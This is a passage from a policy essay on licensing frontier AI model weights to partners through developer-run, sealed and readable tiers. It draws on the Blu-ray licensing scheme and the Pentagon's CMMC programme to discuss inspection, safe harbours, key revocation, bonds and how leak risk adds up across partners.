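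Under that division, the partner would defend itself after any leak by blaming a foreign state. About a dozen of RAND's 38 attack methods are probably feasible only for states, but states can use the others too, so the method used will often not show who the attacker was. The partner should therefore have to prove that a state was responsible. Its liability should not depend on whether its own government accuses one, because that government may have diplomatic reasons to stay silent.

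An attacker-based standard is also hard to test, because a laboratory can buy a debugger but can't reproduce an attack by a foreign intelligence service. The licence would need a list of minimum protections that an inspector can check, such as a rule that no one person can approve new software for machines that hold the weights. A partner that failed any item would be in breach even if nobody had stolen anything, and meeting the whole list would not excuse a theft by its own administrator.

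### Three tiers

The tiers differ in who can read the weights. In the developer-run tier, the developer operates its own machines at the partner's site, and the partner supplies a locked room, power and a network connection. In the sealed tier, the partner owns the machines, but the developer holds the decryption key and releases it only to processors that pass remote attestation. In the readable tier, the partner has a copy that its staff can read.

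| Tier | Who can read the weights | Can the developer cut off access? | Models it might receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run | The developer's staff | Yes, unless someone has broken into the machines | The newest models, except any too dangerous to leave the developer's own sites |
| Sealed | Nobody at the partner, if the hardware works | Yes, unless someone has already extracted the weights | Models already on general sale whose theft would be costly but not catastrophic |
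| Readable | The partner's authorised staff | No | Models that add little to what anyone can already download |

The last column applies the lesson from 1080p films that a weaker tier should receive something much less valuable. RAND likewise says that the right level of security depends partly on whether comparable capabilities are already available elsewhere. A developer could move models down the tiers as they age, but only after testing what a thief could do with them. An old model that can help design a biological weapon would still be dangerous after better models had replaced it.

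Each tier would also need a minimum security standard for the site, because a readable copy in a well-guarded government laboratory may be safer than a sealed copy in a poorly secured data centre. For the newest models, the developer could borrow protections from the weight enclaves in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues.

Some partners fit the tiers badly. A classified network with no outside connection cannot request a key from the developer each day. The developer would have to either install a key server inside the network and send staff with security clearance to run it, or give the partner a readable copy of the weights.

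Irdeto's licensing software may be enough to protect a model that improves video. But if a phone maker ships the same model on ten million phones, one skilled owner could extract it and share it with everyone. A developer should assume that any model on a consumer device can be read from the day the device goes on sale.

### A cloud company applies

Suppose a cloud company with four data centres wants to host a developer's newest model on its own machines. Under the scheme, it can host that model if the developer's staff run the machines, or a model already on general sale if it runs them itself. The company has spent heavily on its own chips, so it chooses the sealed tier.

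The company's application lists every place where the weights would be readable, and two of them are a problem. First, sixty engineers normally work with a readable copy to make models run faster on the company's chips. They agree to use a dummy model instead, and the developer checks the compressed version. Second, an outside repair firm opens machines unsupervised at one of the four data centres. A repair worker could install a device like the one in the TEE.fail attack and steal the keys that sign attestation reports. The developer leaves that site out of the licence until the company supervises repairs.

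The remaining three sites can host the model if they pass an independent inspection. The company would rather inspect them itself, since it knows its own systems and has a large security team.

### What self-assessment missed

The US defence department gives its contractors sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical data. Since 2016 they have had to apply 110 security requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. For years, the department mostly relied on the contractors' own statements that they had done so.

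Government experts assessed 220 Pentagon contractors over about three years, and three-quarters had failed to put baseline protections in place, according to Synack's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*. That is a very high failure rate for companies that had already agreed to the rules, but it is not an estimate for all contractors, because the Defense Department chose whom to assess partly by the importance of their work and by known threats. The department's inspector general also issued five audit reports between 2018 and 2023 on contractors' inconsistent use of the required protections.

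A single score can be badly wrong, as the case of the defence contractor MORSECORP shows. According to the Department of Justice, the company gave itself 104 in January 2021, on a scale from minus 203 to 110. In July 2022, an outside consultant told it that its score was actually minus 142. Alston & Bird's *DOJ settles False Claims Act case with MORSECORP over cybersecurity program* explains that the company had implemented only 22% of the controls. MORSECORP later agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

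The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) resembles a graded licence. The department announced CMMC in 2019 to replace what it called a "self-attestation" model of security, and the 2024 rule established the final version. Companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Most of those with more sensitive information need an outside assessor to check 110 requirements every three years. For the most sensitive work, government assessors check another 24. A contractor without the required status cannot win the contract, and its subcontractors must meet the requirements too.

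A contractor can also get a conditional pass if it scores at least 80% and its missing protections are on a permitted list. It may then start work and has 180 days to add those protections. A developer should not copy this rule, because somebody could steal the weights during that time. The cloud company in the example would receive no weights until it had closed every gap.

### Why the Pentagon stopped

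The department began requiring self-assessments under the new system in November 2025. It planned to require independent assessments from 10 November 2026, but on 13 July 2026 it suspended that step and ordered a review.

Cost was a major reason. The law firm Troutman (2026) cites a US Small Business Administration estimate that certification could cost a small firm about $593,800. The defence department's estimates for an assessment had ranged from $4,042 to $117,768. The $593,800 figure probably includes more than the assessor's fee, but the cost could deter a small machine shop from taking military work on either agency's estimate.

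The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also criticised the method, saying "Compliance doesn't equal security" and calling for continuous checks instead of an inspection at one moment (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). She added that CMMC protected data but did not cover the protection of production lines. Officials received more than 1,100 responses to the review, and over half supported the pause. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

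Meanwhile, the department relies on self-assessments again, with some government inspections. Contractors' scores reached a record average of 51 in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). Yet only 65% of the contractors surveyed were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% a year earlier. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services and benefits from such doubts, but the contractors had little reason to invent them.

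Outside assessors seem to find problems that preparation misses. MeriTalk reported that 63% of surveyed contractors that had undergone an independent assessment said they passed on the first attempt. More than a third therefore did not, although 97% had paid outside specialists to help them prepare.

CMMC is good evidence against letting AI partners assess themselves, but weaker evidence against independent assessment. The Defense Department expected about 8,350 medium and large companies to need an outside assessor, and GAO warned that there might not be enough assessors. An AI developer, by contrast, might have five or ten partners. A cloud company that hosts a frontier model can afford a $600,000 inspection every month, and inspectors could work permanently at its data centres.

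### Choosing the inspector

The developer understands the model's value better than any outsider and has the most to lose from theft. But it also wants the partner's computing capacity, so it has a reason to overlook a problem that would delay a launch. The partner may also refuse to show its chip designs to a developer that buys from its competitors. An outside firm avoids both difficulties, but if the partner chooses and pays it, the firm has the same conflict of interest as a laboratory that depends on device makers for work.

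It would be better for partners to pay into a common fund, which a separate body would use to hire inspectors and rotate them between sites. A government agency could inspect partners that hold the most dangerous models, as one does at the top level of CMMC. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, a policy proposal for the United States, would let private firms gradually take over some safety checks. The government would have to approve those firms and would always keep the power to act if they failed.

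Inspection works less well when the partner is a government. A defence ministry is unlikely to admit a private firm's inspectors to a classified site, and if it uses its own inspectors, it is assessing itself. An inspection agency outside the ministry would be better, though the developer would still have to trust its findings without seeing the evidence.

GAO also warned that frequent waivers could undermine the whole CMMC programme. Officials could excuse contractors from its requirements if outside factors caused serious difficulties. An AI developer would be tempted to grant similar waivers whenever its largest partner was about to miss a deadline. The licence should let only the inspection body grant an exception, and require that body to tell the other partners.

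In the example, the inspectors find that one of the cloud company's administrators can add a program to the approved list without anyone else's consent. That program could read the weights inside the protected area and send them out. The company's security team had missed this because it had tested only whether outsiders could change the list. The company starts requiring a second person to approve changes to the list, the inspectors return, and the developer sends the encrypted weights.

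### Should passing protect the partner?

AACS LA's safe harbour protects a maker from damages over anything the official tests covered. The cloud company would like the same protection. Having paid for the inspection and followed the instructions, it can argue that the inspector is responsible for any undiscovered fault.

A full safe harbour would be a mistake in a licence for model weights. The partner sees its own systems every day and is the party most likely to notice a new weakness, so the licence should encourage it to keep looking for them. AACS LA's safe harbour does little to encourage this.

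Without a safe harbour, however, the partner has a reason to hide its mistakes. If an engineer discovers that crash reports have been copying part of the weights to an ordinary disk, reporting it would give the developer evidence for a lawsuit. A limited safe harbour could reward reporting by exempting the partner from damages for a fault in an inspected protection, provided it had given the inspectors accurate information and told the developer within 24 hours of finding the fault.

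This protection should last perhaps 90 days from the inspection and end early if the partner changes the inspected system. It should never prevent the developer from withholding keys. A partner that lied to the inspectors would lose the protection entirely.

False statements can also have consequences outside the contract. In the United States, a contractor that misstates its cybersecurity to the government can be sued under the False Claims Act, the law used against MORSECORP. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that the suspension does not reduce this risk. The act concerns claims for government money, so it would not usually help a developer deceived by a private partner. The developer would have to rely on its contract or an ordinary fraud claim.

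### What the developer can take away

Eight months later, researchers disclose a flaw in the chip that signs the cloud company's attestation reports. An attacker could use it to make an unprotected machine look protected. The developer can stop sending keys to the affected machines. If those machines need a new key each day, they will stop running the model within 24 hours.

The developer's own customers would lose service too. The same pressure led streaming services to keep serving old phones and Microsoft to leave a stolen certificate valid for two years. A developer that decides during the emergency will probably delay. The licence should therefore set the response in advance, for example by requiring the developer to withhold keys from any machine that still has a serious flaw 72 hours after the flaw is published. The developer would need spare capacity elsewhere to make this credible.

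The developer cannot recall readable weights that someone has already copied, though it can refuse to supply its next model. It has no key to withhold in the readable tier.

Reporting becomes more important at that point, because the developer and the authorities may still have time to find the thief or prepare for misuse. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a bill in the US Congress, would count unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. The bill is not law, so the licence would need its own reporting deadline.

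The threat to withhold the next model is also weak against a cloud company that the developer needs. AACS LA lets a competent authority order a revocation. A licence for weights could similarly let a government agency order the developer to stop supplying keys, so that the decision would not rest with the developer alone.

### A penalty large enough to matter

A leading model might cost $500 million to train, in line with the estimate in *AI Security Priorities*. The $8 million penalty in the Blu-ray licence would cover 1.6% of that cost, without counting lost sales or harm from misuse.

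Such a low penalty would also give the partner too little reason to spend on security. Suppose the yearly chance of a leak at its sites is 1%. An $8 million penalty then has an expected cost of $80,000 a year, so the penalty alone would justify spending no more than that each year to remove the risk. The developer's expected loss on a $500 million model is $5 million a year, and it would want the partner to spend up to that amount. Concern for its reputation would push the partner to spend more than $80,000, but the developer shouldn't have to depend on that.

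A bond would be stronger. The partner could deposit $500 million with a bank before receiving the weights, and lose it if an arbitrator found that a breach of the licence had let weights leak from its sites. The developer would avoid years of litigation over whether the partner could pay. A large cloud company could raise that sum, but a university or a small company probably could not, so bonds would favour partners that are already powerful. A ministry is unlikely to post one.

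Even with the money in a bank, it would be difficult to prove which partner leaked the weights. If four organisations hold the same model and a copy appears online, each will blame the others. The developer could put a different hidden mark in each partner's copy, much as Mistral had watermarked the copy that leaked. But a state that stole the weights would keep them secret, so there would be no stolen copy to examine.

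An insurer might provide money and also inspect the data centre, because it would want to see the site before setting a price. It would have little to base that price on, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. Cyber insurance often excludes attacks by states, which are among the attackers a developer fears most.

Criminal law can deter people whom contractual penalties do not. An engineer considering a bribe will not worry about the employer's bond but may worry about prison, and the conviction of former Google engineer Linwei Ding makes that threat credible. Prosecution is much less useful against a foreign intelligence officer who never enters the country. No penalty compensates the public for an attack carried out with a stolen model, so heavier penalties cannot justify putting a dangerous model in a weaker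 tier.

### How the risk adds up

The chance of a leak grows with the number of partners, even if each one is careful. If each partner has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in any year, and leaks at different partners are independent, the chance of at least one leak over three years is about 9% with three partners (1 − 0.99⁹, for nine partner-years) and about 26% with ten. The 1% rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the true rate.

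If each partner has a yearly chance *p* of a leak, the chance of at least one leak among *n* partners over *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*). The table gives this chance for three years.

| Yearly chance per partner | One partner | Three partners | Ten partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 26% |
| 5% | 14% | 37% | 79% |

Assuming that partners leak independently probably makes the total too high. Several cloud companies may use the same processors, so one flaw could expose them all. In the extreme case where ten partners always leaked at the same time, the three-year risk at 1% a year would be 3%, the same as for one partner. But a flaw shared by ten partners is worth more to an attacker, who will work harder to find it, so the chance of a leak at each partner could rise.

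One bad partner can add more risk of a leak than many good ones combined. If nine partners each have a yearly risk of 0.1% and a tenth has 5%, the chance of a leak over three years is about 16.5%. Without the tenth partner, the chance is under 3%. Inspectors would therefore do more good by identifying the worst applicant than by making small improvements at the others.

A developer could limit the total risk of a leak across all its partners. If it accepted a 5% risk over three years, it could have one partner at 1% a year or 17 partners at 0.1%. But no certificate can show which of these rates a partner has. A clean record doesn't settle it either, because ten partners with a yearly risk of 1% each would have a 74% chance of going three years without a leak. The developer should assume the higher rate and keep the number of partners small.

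### Is the licence worth having?

The case for a graded licence begins with the small number of partners. More than 300 companies licensed CSS, and they sold players to millions of people whom no inspector could visit. Only a few cloud companies hold frontier weights. They keep them at fixed sites, on machines that can report daily what software they are running. A developer could therefore inspect its partners continuously, whereas a Blu-ray licensor gets one closer inspection of each player design. These partners also have valuable businesses to protect, which makes deliberate theft less likely than at a small, failing manufacturer.

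Several partners already hold weights under private terms. A written licence would at least settle whose engineers count as insiders and what happens after a chip flaw is found, which the parties would otherwise argue about during an incident.

A serious objection is that the partners that need the strictest supervision are often those the developer depends on most. A right to cut off a cloud company means little if using it would also shut down the developer's own service. Splitting the work between several providers would make the threat to cut one off more believable, but each additional provider holds another copy of the weights. If each provider has a 1% yearly risk of compromise, moving from one provider to three raises the three-year risk from 3% to about 9%.

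Certificates can also encourage developers to share weights with more partners. A board that would reject a tenth partner on instinct may approve one that has a certificate and a bond, even though the total risk still grows. The licence could then leave the model less safe overall while making each partner safer. A binding cap on the number of partners would prevent this, which suggests that someone other than the developer should set it.

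### Keeping the weights at home

A developer could keep the weights and offer only hosted access, which is simpler than any licence. Anthropic has sold Claude this way through Microsoft's Foundry service. *Beyond the Binary* similarly suggests environments where researchers can work with a model without direct access to its raw weights, which would serve many scientists better than a download.

The developer would still be a target itself. If its own sites have a 5% yearly risk of a leak, the chance of a leak over three years is 14% without any partners and about 22% with three partners at 1% a year each. Refusing partners avoids the increase but leaves most of the risk. A developer that rents its computers cannot avoid partners altogether, so its realistic choice is to use the developer-run or sealed tier with a few cloud companies and give nobody a readable copy of a frontier model.

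Governments are likely to object to that choice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises states to keep weights they have lawfully obtained, and the computers to run them, in case a foreign supplier withdraws access. The sealed tier is safer for the developer because a copy stops working when the developer withholds a key, but for the same reason it does not protect a state against losing access.

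A developer and a government could compromise by adopting a fixed list of grounds for revocation, as AACS LA does. They would give the decryption key to a third party in a neutral country, which would stop supplying it only after a leak, a serious unrepaired flaw or a similar event named in the licence. The government would then keep its access during a commercial dispute with the developer. It would still need enough computers of its own to run the weights, and it would have to trust the neutral country to resist pressure from the developer's government.
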